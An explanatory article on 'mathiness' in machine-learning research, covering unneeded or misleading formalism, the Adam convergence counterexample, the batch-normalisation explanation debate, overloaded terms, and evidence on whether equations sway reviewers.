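# Excessive formality in machine-learning writing, and what counts as an explanation of a model

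## What is meant by too much formality, and by explaining a model?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers publish mainly in short conference papers, and critics within the field have complained for years that some of these papers include mathematics that their claims don't need or that doesn't support them. A separate complaint is about research that tries to explain what these programs do. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers in this area have devised dozens of methods and several exact definitions but still don't agree on what an explanation is. Both complaints are about the gap between an exact statement and what a reader takes it to mean in ordinary language.

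### Models, predictions and papers

A model is a function that turns inputs into an output and has adjustable numbers called parameters. In the most common setting, researchers start with examples for which they know the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs are close to those answers. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a hospital model that estimates whether a patient in critical care will die. If x is what the hospital knows about the patient and y is whether the patient dies, training looks for parameters θ that bring the model's output, f_θ(x), close to y. The model has to do this for new patients as well as those in the training data.

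A feature is one input variable. In the hospital, it might be the patient's age or whether they had an earlier illness; in a photograph, it is the value of one pixel. Some features, such as age, mean something to a person on their own, but a single pixel does not, and a ratio that an engineer calculated from several measurements may not either.

A prediction is the model's output for one input, whether or not it concerns the future. A 30% risk of death is a prediction, and so is the label "tumour" on a scan. Explaining how the model computed a patient's 30% risk need not help answer the medical question of why the patient died, or vice versa.

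A neural network is a model made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The weights are the parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Training sets them through many small corrections, each of which reduces the error a little. Nobody picks the weights by hand, so an engineer can have all of them and still not know what the network does with them.

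A large language model is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They usually train it further to follow instructions. To produce an answer, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. This describes the form of the computation but not how capable the model is.

Research on these topics appears mainly at yearly conferences, the best known being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. At NeurIPS (2026), authors anonymously submit up to nine pages and put longer proofs in appendices, which do not count toward the limit. Reviewers bid for papers, then write reports in which they score quality, clarity, significance and originality, give an overall score, and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. The authors reply, a discussion follows, and an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, makes the decision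 with a more senior colleague. ICML asks its area chairs to check that every submission has four qualified reviewers. NeurIPS reviewers who choose a confidence of 1, 2 or 3 are stating that they did not check the mathematics carefully, so a paper can be accepted even if none of its reviewers worked through the proofs.

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR (2026) had 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each.

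### Formal claims, empirical claims and intuitions

A formal claim is a statement whose terms are exact enough for someone to prove or refute it. For example, a linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that one can prove that training such a model will arrive at a unique solution, even on a dataset nobody has seen yet. The proof needs no experiment and covers every dataset that meets its conditions, but it doesn't show whether the solution is accurate enough for a hospital.

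An empirical claim is about what happens when somebody runs a system or examines data, and it is supported by measurement. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, cite a study by Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning of a well-known test of reading comprehension for machines. The study found that a single sentence of the news article was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required several sentences. Someone had to go through the questions to learn this, because no theorem could have established it.

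An intuition is a hunch about why something works, stated too loosely to prove and not backed by an experiment. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units, and its inventors offered an intuition for it by comparing it at some length to sexual reproduction. Lipton and Steinhardt cite this as good practice because the comparison appears in a section headed "Motivation", so readers will not mistake it for a finding.

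### Mathiness

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer calls writing in which such boundaries disappear "mathiness." He says it mixes words and symbols, as mathematical theory does, but leaves "ample room for slippage" between the two and between theoretical and empirical statements.

Romer's example of theory done properly is Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth. Solow tied the word "capital" to a variable in his equations, to figures in the national accounts, and to machines and buildings that anyone can see. Romer contrasts this with a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, whose equations include an input to production called "location". Location has no unit and refers to nothing a person could observe, yet McGrattan and Prescott assert that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether another seventy-year-old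 retiree adds as much location as another five-year-old child, and nothing in the equations answers this.

The same article gives a subtler case, in which the algebra is correct but the authors describe it wrongly. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll had a model in which growth settles at a positive rate γ, given an assumption about knowledge that is hard to justify. As a substitute, they assumed that knowledge is limited at the start and that new knowledge arrives at some very low rate β. They called the two versions observationally equivalent. Romer checked the limits and found that growth does approach γ over time if β is fixed, but that growth at any fixed date, however late, falls towards zero as β shrinks. Every real observation has a date, so anyone who measured the two economies would find them very different.

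Romer distinguishes mathiness from plain error. He mentions a flawed proof in another paper by Lucas but declines to call it mathiness, since anyone who does mathematics makes such mistakes. He worries about what happens when readers can no longer tell mathiness from real mathematical theory. He compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car pay less for all cars, and the sellers of good ones leave. Readers who have wasted enough hours on empty equations stop reading equations, and then nobody has a reason to write good ones.

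Lipton and Steinhardt applied Romer's term "mathiness" to machine learning three years later, as one of four bad habits they saw in the field's papers. They quote his definition only as far as the slippage between natural and formal language. They use the term for writing that tangles formal and informal claims, where vague definitions can hide a fault in the theory, or technical depth can make a weak prose argument look stronger. They dropped Romer's accusation that rival camps of economists were engaged in politics in disguise, and they take some of their examples from their own papers.

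On either version, whether a paper is too formal doesn't depend on how many equations it has. Twenty pages of proof are appropriate if each symbol clearly corresponds to something in the claim, but even one theorem can be too much if it is only decorative.

### What there is to explain

Researchers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how to evaluate explanation methods, distinguishes it from the explanans, the output meant to explain it. If a network labels a photograph and a second program colours the regions that mattered most, the labelling is the explanandum and the coloured map is the explanans. The distinction is useful because people try to explain many different things, and Haufe and colleagues complain that the field uses the word "explanation" indiscriminately for all of them.

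Explaining a model most often means explaining a single prediction. For example, a patient's family may want to know why the model rated the patient as high-risk. Methods that answer such questions are called local methods. Their explanations may not apply to other inputs. Lipton warns that changing one pixel in an image can produce a very different map of which pixels were important.

Someone deciding whether to install the model wants to know how it behaves in general. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) distinguishes global techniques, which explain the whole model, from local ones, which explain a single prediction. In the hospital, a global method would give age one score for the whole model, while a local method would give it a different score for each patient. Lipton retells a case that shows why the global view is useful. A pneumonia model had assigned a lower risk of death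 to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive.

Neither question is about a network's inner workings. Two networks can give identical outputs for every input and compute them differently, so even a complete account of behaviour doesn't show how a network computes its outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the contrast with an oracle, which people can believe because it has been right before. Researchers who study the mechanism want grounds for belief that come from the content of the computation, and they regard the network's internal steps as the reason for its prediction.

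The last thing to be explained is the success of a training method, rather than a trained model. Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers that pass between layers during training, works well in practice. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced it in 2015, attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of those numbers during training. Lipton and Steinhardt object that Ioffe and Szegedy never specify how to measure this change, that later work casts doubt on their account, and that other researchers meanwhile repeated it as established fact. Lipton and Steinhardt also cite an experiment showing that ordinary networks can learn training data with randomly assigned labels. A network that can memorise random labels could have memorised the real data too, so limited capacity cannot explain why it does well on new cases.

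Philosophers, for their part, disagree about what would make an answer to any of these questions an explanation.

### How a defined word turns back into an ordinary one

The two subjects meet when a researcher gives an ordinary word such as "explanation" a technical definition and proves a theorem about whatever satisfies it. The theorem may be entirely correct, but the abstract, the press, or the next paper then restates the result using the word in its ordinary sense. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) describes the typical paper on a new method in much this way. Such a paper opens with the importance of explainability, proceeds to derivations and experiments, and ends by claiming to have contributed to explainability, usually without evidence for that claim.

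"Interpretability" is the best-documented instance. Lipton and Steinhardt class it among what the computer scientist Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which pack several meanings together. Lipton had distinguished its meanings two years earlier. A model might count as interpretable because a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, because each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, because its training provably converges, or because someone can extract useful information from it afterwards. A model can be interpretable in one sense but not another. For example, the training of a linear model with thousands of features is well understood, but no one could hold the model in mind. Lipton concluded that whether linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, as is commonly claimed, depends on the meaning, and that authors who wrote as if there were only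 one meaning were using the term in a "quasi-mathematical" way.

Suppose a paper defines an interpretable model as a linear one with at most ten non-zero weights, and proves that a certain algorithm finds the most accurate such model. This is a formal claim about counting weights, but a doctor who reads that the algorithm yields "interpretable" models will expect to learn something from the weights, such as whether vaccination lowers the risk of flu. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The theorem holds in both cases, but in one of them the doctor would draw the wrong conclusion about vaccination.

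More definitions have appeared since. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) writes the task as minimising a model's error on the condition that the model is "interpretable" for some recipient. The formula keeps the word in quotation marks because the conditions that would replace it are an open question, which the paper then tries to answer. *GFGE* (2026) distinguishes five capacities, among them the interpretability of data, of a model and of an explanation, and ties the interpretability of a model to what a given observer can understand about a given question. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability mainly as a matter of the model's form, independent of data and of anyone's knowledge of the subject. It holds that fully understanding a model's structure also depends on access, released code, documentation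 and whether others could retrain the model. Results about any of these could appear under the same title, even though they concern different things.

Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from the three big conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 20% of the papers stressed theory, but only 11% formally defined the kind of explanation they sought, and the theory was mostly about side issues. The percentages are rough, because the team checked only 25 of the model's answers against its own and agreed with 88% of them. The gap still suggests that a fair number of papers prove results about explanation without defining what they mean by it.

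In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe the same pattern across AI vocabulary and call it "glosslighting". A familiar word attracts an audience, and the writer can fall back on its narrow definition when someone objects. Their examples include "introspection", which in one technical usage means that a model reports a fact about itself that a stronger model cannot work out from the first model's training data. They add that mixed audiences and the rewards for striking language are enough to produce this effect without anyone intending it.

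It can be reasonable to give an ordinary word a technical meaning, as Solow did with "capital", but it is hard to show that the definition captures the word. Bordt and colleagues argue that this cannot be strictly proved, because the word's ordinary meaning is informal, but that there can be good arguments for it. One such argument is that different definitions turn out to be equivalent. In the 1930s, several mathematicians tried to define what it means for a function to be computable, and their definitions looked nothing alike but all proved equivalent. Another is to list the properties any acceptable definition must have and show that only one candidate has them all. Bordt and colleagues find no such convergence among feature attribution methods, which score each feature's share in a prediction. Different methods give very different scores, so they cannot all be capturing the same idea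 of importance. They are more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the input would have changed the output. A rejected loan applicant, for example, can see what question such an explanation answers and that the answer may not apply to the next applicant.

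## How can mathematics hide what a paper claims?

Mathiness is one of four bad habits that Lipton and Steinhardt describe in machine-learning papers. Authors also present speculation as explanation, fail to find out which part of a new system produced its improvement, and misuse words, either by choosing technical terms with everyday connotations or by stretching terms that already had exact meanings. The failure to trace improvements is mainly a fault of experiments. In one case, gains that researchers had credited to complicated new network designs came from more careful tuning, and a design hardly changed since 1997 did best once it too was carefully tuned. The other three habits can make a claim look more exact or better supported than it is.

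### A theorem beside the point: the Adam optimiser

A spurious theorem doesn't support the paper's main claim, even if its proof is valid, but a reader who sees a proof may trust the whole paper more. Steinhardt gives an example from his own work, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the learning algorithm he was proposing. Lipton and Steinhardt also point to the paper that introduced Adam, one of the most cited in science, as evidence that the practice is widespread.

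Adam is an optimiser, a procedure for making the small corrections that train a network. The loss measures the model's error, and the gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter downhill in proportion to its slope. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each parameter: m, the average of recent slopes, and v, the average of their squares. The parameter then moves by α·m/√v, where α is a chosen step size. Because of the division by √v, the moves would stay the same if every slope were a hundred times steeper. Two settings between 0 and 1, β₁ and β₂, control how slowly old slopes fade from m and v. Kingma and Ba recommend 0.9 and 0.999.

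The Adam paper's theorem concerns regret, which is the algorithm's total loss minus the total for the best single point chosen with hindsight. At each step, the algorithm picks a point before it receives the loss function for that step. Under the theorem, Adam's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks to zero. The theorem requires every loss to be convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. It also requires the step size and β₁ to shrink over time, whereas the algorithm as printed keeps both fixed.

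The losses of neural networks are not convex. Kingma and Ba write that their analysis does not apply to such problems, and they report experiments in which Adam often beat other methods on them anyway. The paper doesn't make a false claim about networks, but its abstract mentions the theorem alongside the experiments. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the theorem guarantees Adam's performance on networks, which only the experiments support.

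The proof was also wrong. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) traced the error to an assumption that the effective step size, α/√v, never grows. In Adam it can grow, because a large slope raises v only temporarily, and the steps get longer again as v falls.

Their counterexample has only one parameter, x, between −1 and 1. The losses are 3x, −x and −x, repeated forever. Each cycle adds up to 3x − x − x = x, so the best fixed value of x is −1. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, derive formulas for the running averages once they have settled into a cycle. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, these formulas give the moves below, in multiples of the step size and ignoring the ends of the interval.

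| Loss | Slope | Move by gradient descent | √v | Move by Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 3 left | 2.86 | 1.05 left |
| −x | −1 | 1 right | 1.31 | 0.76 right |
| −x | −1 | 1 right | 1.04 | 0.97 right |
| Net | | 1 left | | 0.68 right |

The steep slope should count three times as much as a shallow one, but it also increases √v, and dividing by √v cancels most of its weight. By the time the shallow slopes arrive, v has mostly fallen back, so Adam drifts right until it reaches +1, the worst point available. The three losses add up to 1 there and to −1 at the best point, so Adam's loss is 2 higher than the minimum in every cycle, and its average regret never falls to zero.

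Adam's failure doesn't depend on setting β₂ to 0.1, which is far from what anyone uses. Reddi and colleagues also ran Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, on one slope of 1,010 followed by a hundred of −10, and it again went to the wrong end. They proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ below √β₂, Adam fails on some convex problem. Heilman and Mohanty have since removed that restriction, using slopes no larger than 3, and extended the result to several related optimizers, including AdamW and Muon.

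Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad as a repair. It divides by the largest v so far, so that the effective step size cannot grow. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that its convergence proof treated settings as equal when they were not, and supplied a new proof. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) raises a different, more practical objection by giving simple non-convex problems on which AMSGrad can settle at a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby.

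Developers kept using Adam despite this. ICLR (2025) gave the original paper its Test of Time award, citing faster and more stable training. Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, even though AMSGrad has better guarantees. They also note that developers used Adam to train GPT-3, and AdamW to train Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. The settings for all three fall within the range where Reddi and colleagues had proved that Adam can fail.

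Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain how both facts can hold. The counterexample fixes the settings first and then constructs a problem on which they fail, whereas an engineer tunes the settings to a given problem. "For every choice of settings there is a bad problem" is compatible with "for every problem there is a good choice of settings". Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the second statement. For a fixed problem that meets their conditions, Adam approaches points where the slope is zero, or at least gets near them, if β₂ is large enough and β₁ is below √β₂. They also tried 2,500 combinations of settings on two standard sets of images, and when β₂ was large, almost any β₁ worked well. Their theorem covers non-convex losses, but it doesn't guarantee that the points Adam approaches are good ones, since the slope is also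 zero at the top of a hill.

People presumably adopted Adam because it trained their networks quickly, and the error in the proof didn't change that evidence. This suggests that the theorem had not been supporting the main claim. The theorem was still useful. Because Kingma and Ba had stated it exactly, others could find the false step and learn that a short memory for rare, large gradients can do harm. The counterexample needs the same care as the original theorem. It proves that Adam can fail on some convex problem, but whether Adam is unsafe for training networks is an empirical question that the proof doesn't settle.

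### Claims that only sound like theorems

Readers could check the theorem about Adam, but a sentence that reads like a theorem is harder to deal with when no theorem is given. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued that large networks are hard to train mostly because of saddle points. At a local minimum the loss rises in every direction, while at a saddle point it rises in some directions and falls in others, like the ground at a mountain pass. The loss can be so flat around a saddle point that training becomes very slow and seems to have reached a minimum.

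Part of their evidence came from a physics paper on Gaussian random fields, which are randomly generated landscapes. In high dimensions, they wrote, all local minima of such a field are "likely to have an error very close to that of the global minimum". Lipton and Steinhardt could not tell exactly what this means. It might mean that the gap shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, which someone could prove or refute, or only that a formula gives a small gap for typical numbers, which is a weaker claim and depends on the numbers chosen. They think it is partly the second. On either reading, applying the result to the loss of a real network takes a further, empirical step. Lipton and Steinhardt add that the paper they criticize states its broader point, that minima tend to have lower loss than saddle points, more clearly and tests it by experiment.

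Authors can also cite a real theorem to support a claim it doesn't imply. The "no free lunch" theorem states, roughly, that no learning procedure beats any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a model has to label two new patients as high or low risk. If all four possible pairs of correct labels are equally likely, any pair of guesses will get one label right on average, whatever the model has learned.

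The "no free lunch" theorem doesn't show that guarantees are impossible, but Lipton and Steinhardt complain that papers commonly cite it as if it did, to justify rules of thumb that have no guarantee. The theorem depends on treating all problems alike, an assumption almost nobody would make about patients. If similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, some pairs of answers become more likely than others, and a procedure that exploits this can have a guarantee. A passing citation of the theorem lets an author avoid the useful question of which assumption about the data a method needs.

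### An explanation without a measure: batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, give a full mathematical description of their method. A network usually trains on small groups of examples at a time. For each unit, the method takes the unit's values across the group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by γ and adds β, two numbers that the network learns. One image classifier trained with this method reached the same accuracy as the original in a fourteenth of the training steps.

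Ioffe and Szegedy are much less exact about why batch normalisation works, which they attribute to reducing internal covariate shift. They write the network as F₂(F₁(u, Θ₁), Θ₂), where F₁ stands for the early layers and F₂ for the later ones. Whenever training changes the early parameters Θ₁, the later layers receive differently distributed inputs and have to readjust. This intuition is reasonable and the formula is correct, but neither provides the measure of the shift that Lipton and Steinhardt found missing. Two distributions can differ in their mean, spread or shape, or in how units vary together, and Ioffe and Szegedy acknowledge that the joint distribution can still change after normalisation. Without a measure, nobody could check whether the method reduced the shift or whether reducing it sped up training.

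The paper's abstract states as fact that the shifting inputs slow training down, but in the body Ioffe and Szegedy only "expect" more stable inputs to speed it up. A year later, *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credited them with identifying "an important problem" and proposed another technique for removing it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by making the layers' inputs unstable again. They trained a standard image network without batch normalisation, with it, and with random noise added straight after each normalisation. The noise had a non-zero mean and a distribution that changed at every step, so the inputs to later layers kept shifting. If the method worked by keeping those inputs stable, the noisy version should have lost most of the benefit. Instead, it trained almost as well as the version without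 noise and much better than the plain network, even though its inputs were less stable than the plain network's. Adding the same amount of noise to the plain network stopped it from training at all.

Defenders of the original account could object that the mean and spread of the inputs are not the kind of shift that matters, so Santurkar and colleagues also used a measure closer to the idea that later layers have to readjust. For each layer, they calculated the gradient before and after updating the earlier layers, and took the size of the difference as the shift. Batch normalisation often made this shift larger. The contrast was sharpest in a 25-layer linear network. The normalised version trained far better even though its two gradients were nearly unrelated, while the plain version had almost no shift throughout training.

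These experiments don't rule out every sense of the phrase, since they used only two kinds of network and someone could propose a third measure. But anyone who still wants to use the phrase as an explanation now has to justify doing so.

Santurkar and colleagues suggest instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. When the loss is smooth, the gradient at one point is a good guide to the gradient a little further on, so training can take bigger steps. They measured how much the gradient changed along each step, and early in training it differed by a factor of nearly a hundred between networks with and without batch normalisation. Other ways of rescaling the values smoothed the loss and sped up training about as much, even though some of them left the inputs less stable than no rescaling at all.

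They also prove theorems about smoothness, and the question they asked about the older explanation applies to these too. The main theorems compare two networks with identical weights at a single moment, one of which has an added normalisation layer, with γ and β held fixed. Under those conditions, they bound how steep the loss can be. They don't cover a whole training run, so the link to faster training rests on the experiments. One lemma concludes that batch normalisation also gives training a better starting point, but *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) contradicts this. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers another possible explanation, that the method lets training adjust the length of a weight vector separately from its direction. These explanations may all be partly right, but each is specific enough to test.

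The original explanation is still in use. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (November 2026) says that batch normalisation is used to solve the problem of internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives both accounts, calls them complementary, and says that the smoothness account is easier to test directly. Ioffe seems to have taken the later work seriously. When the paper won a Test of Time award in 2025, ICML listed the talk as "Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected", and the blog post *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025) reports that he reviewed later research for and against the proposed reasons.

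### Terms that bring in a claim of their own

The name "internal covariate shift" also benefited from borrowing an established term. In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between an input and its right answer stays the same. For example, a hospital might start to see older patients, although age affects their risk just as it did before. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the batch normalisation paper uses the term for a change in the inputs but omits the condition that the relation stays the same. The paper was so influential that, when they wrote, it was the first result in a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift".

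They give other examples of overloaded terms. A "generative model" used to mean a model of how the data are distributed, but later authors applied the term to anything that produces realistic-looking output. The looser use hides that some of these systems can't do things the older definition would lead readers to expect, such as fill in one part of an input given another. "Generalisation" can mean doing well on new cases from the same source as the training data, or on cases from a quite different source. If a theorem bounds a model's error in the first sense, a hospital administrator may think the bound also holds at a hospital where the model has never been used.

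A suggestive term is a new technical term that already has an everyday meaning. Researchers have called parts of their systems "curiosity", "fear" and "thought vectors". Lipton and Steinhardt don't want to ban such names, which can record where an idea came from. They worry that authors use them to suggest things they haven't argued for, and that later authors will confuse readers whether they keep the name or replace it. They also object to calling a skin-cancer classifier "dermatologist-level", because it had a low error rate only on test images that resembled its training images, while a dermatologist has to deal with any case a patient brings in.

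A formula can make this worse by making the borrowed word seem precise. Papers on fairness have taken terms such as "disparate impact" from legal doctrine and applied them to simple equations about a model's predictions. Lipton and Steinhardt think this misleads policymakers about how easy it is to build ethical requirements into a system. They also criticise an equation in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that relates intelligence to "optimization power". The equation assumes that a single number can measure each of these, and that assumption needs an argument.

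### Correct theorems that are hard to read

A theorem can be correct and relevant and still obscure a paper's claim. In the blog post *Precision is not accuracy*, the machine-learning researcher John Langford describes three ways in which authors complicate a simple result. One is to state the result in the most general setting they can manage, usually because they want to get everything out of an idea. This buries the idea and discourages other researchers, who find the paper hard to read and have little left to add.

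Others specialise too much. They want to prove that their algorithm works, so they add assumptions until the proof succeeds, and the reader can't keep them all in mind. Langford thinks mathematics serves its purpose only when it guides the design of the algorithm, and he observes that working out how to drop the assumptions often leads to a better algorithm. The remaining fault is obscure notation, with stacked subscripts and badly chosen names. He blames some of the worst cases on old, standard notation that authors have extended beyond its original purpose.

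The title of Langford's post *Precision is not accuracy* refers to a gun that hits the same spot every time, but nowhere near the target. Researchers who don't know how to formalise the real problem may solve a related one precisely instead, and Langford thinks reviewers encourage this. A reader suggested making authors spell out their theorem in the most reasonable setting that meets all its assumptions, so that others can judge whether it matters. Someone warned in reply that this could encourage over-specialised theorems, since an author would only need to find one setting that fits.

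### A constructed example

The following passage is invented. It describes how a hospital might prepare its records before training a model to predict which patients will die.

> Let (xᵢ, yᵢ, rᵢ), for i = 1, …, n, be independent draws from a distribution P, where xᵢ ∈ ℝᵈ is a feature vector, yᵢ ∈ {0, 1} an outcome and rᵢ ∈ {0, 1}ᵈ the observation mask of xᵢ. Define the fully observed index set R = {i : rᵢ = (1, …, 1)} and the restricted empirical risk L_R(θ) = (1/|R|) Σ_{i∈R} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ). Choose θ to minimise L_R. By the law of large numbers, L_R(θ) converges to the population risk E_P[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)] as |R| grows.

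In plain English, the method throws out every patient whose record has a gap and trains the model on the rest. The mask r marks which features the hospital recorded, R is the list of patients with complete records, and L_R is the model's average error on them.

When the method is put that way, readers will naturally ask why some records have gaps. A clerk may have lost a few pages at random, but patients who arrive in a critical state may also die before anyone can run all the tests, so that the incomplete records belong disproportionately to the people most at risk. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients have complete records and 80 of them die, while 80 of the other 200 die as well. The true death rate is 16%, but the rate in the complete records, which the model learns from, is 10%. A model that matches its training data on average will therefore underestimate the risk for the hospital's patients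 as a whole, and collecting more records of the same kind won't help.

The mistake is in the last line of the notation. The law of large numbers shows that L_R approaches the average error among patients with complete records, but the passage replaces this with the average over all patients. The two are the same only if the groups are alike in the relevant respects. The passage never states this assumption, and a reader decoding the masks and index sets could easily miss the switch. The correct limit is E_P[ℓ(f_θ(x), y) | r = (1, …, 1)], where the part after the bar restricts the average to complete records. With that condition written out, readers would have reason to ask the same question about the formula as about the plain sentence.

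## Why do authors add mathematics their claims do not need?

The notation in the hospital passage does nothing for the method. One suspected reason for writing it anyway is that reviewers reward it. Early in his PhD, an experienced postdoc told Zachary Lipton that one of his papers needed more equations. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, the postdoc was describing how reviewing works, not defending it. Equations tend to convince reviewers that a paper has technical depth, even when they are hard to decipher. In *From Zero to Hero*, Weiherer and Egger (2023) joked about the same belief by inventing a program that complicates every equation in a paper until nobody, including the author, can follow it.

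### Suspected causes

Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that the field's rapid growth has made the problem worse, though they call their whole account of the causes speculation. As the field grows, each reviewer has more papers to read, and a smaller share of reviewers are experienced. Inexperienced reviewers may fall for spurious theorems, while experienced reviewers with too many papers may rely on a mental checklist and favour work that fits the usual pattern.

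Lipton and Steinhardt also think that strong results lead people to excuse weak arguments. An author whose system outperforms others may feel free to add an unsupported story or careless mathematics. Reviewers may let this pass because they get only one chance to comment. If they reject the paper, it goes to the next conference, where other reviewers may miss the flaw. Journalists and investors also influence how authors write, but Lipton and Steinhardt's examples of this involve exciting language, such as calling a program a "simulated brain", rather than equations.

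The growth has continued since they wrote. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) count 4,833 reviewed papers for ICLR 2023 and 40,458 for ICLR 2027. By early November 2026, the 2027 papers had about 3.1 reviews each, compared with roughly four in earlier years. The spread of scores for any one paper did not grow between 2023 and 2025, so the ratings don't show that reviewers have become careless. But over the same period, high scores became rarer and more papers landed near the cutoff. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the 2027 selection, 21% of the papers had an average rating exactly at the cutoff. With so many papers tied, an author might think a theorem worth adding even if it improves the odds only slightly.

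Some authors add mathematics without any such calculation. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, on a mailing list for programming-language researchers, Sterling (2026) admitted that even professionals routinely fill their papers with "unnecessary formal junk" that nobody reads carefully. Mae Milano, another researcher on the list, had just described students whose education had consistently rewarded them for burying the reader in formalism to show their work.

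Steinhardt recalls a different motive from his own papers. He says he presented speculation as explanation because he had important intuitions that he hadn't fully developed, and he was reluctant to label a central part of his argument as speculative. The same reluctance could easily also lead an author to express a hunch in unnecessary mathematics.

### Does a meaningless equation impress readers?

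In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether people think better of research when it includes meaningless mathematics. He recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports. Everyone read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about food sharing among a foraging people and one about how a criminal record affects job applicants. Eriksson added a sentence to the first abstract for half of the participants and to the second for the other half. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

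Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the abstract with the equation 4.7 points more than the one without it. Since each abstract carried the equation for half of them, a difference in quality between the two abstracts can't account for this. But the effect varied a lot with what people had studied:

| Area of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
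|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The figures for the first two groups are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the medical group is too small to support any conclusion. The equation swayed people who had read over 100 research reports at least as much as it swayed those who had read 10 to 100.

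Most machine-learning reviewers would belong in the first row, so the experiment gives no direct reason to think that nonsense would impress them, though it doesn't rule it out. Ratings in that group varied widely, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from Eriksson's figures runs from about −6 to +3 points, so a small benefit is possible. Eriksson also points out that he did not test whether mathematical training caused the difference between groups, but he cites a similar 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

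The bigger problem is that the mathematics Lipton and Steinhardt complain about is not usually nonsense. It takes much more work to see that a true theorem is irrelevant than to see that an equation's symbols refer to nothing. A reviewer with many papers to review may not do that work, and NeurIPS lets reviewers state that they did not check the mathematics carefully. But a reviewer has the whole paper and must justify a score in writing, while Eriksson's participants spent about five minutes on two abstracts.

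### Do papers with more equations do better?

Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied real reviews of 28,358 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. They compared the number of equations in a paper with its reviewers' scores for contribution in 2025, and for novelty in 2022 and 2023. Their main measure was Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they have no tendency to rise or fall together.

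The correlation between equations and contribution was 0.054 across 8,586 papers. With so many papers, this is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is very weak. A paper's rank by equations accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in its rank by contribution (0.054 squared). The number of tables correlated more strongly with contribution, at 0.093. The correlations of equations with technical novelty (−0.007) and with novelty of the experiments (0.020) were not distinguishable from zero.

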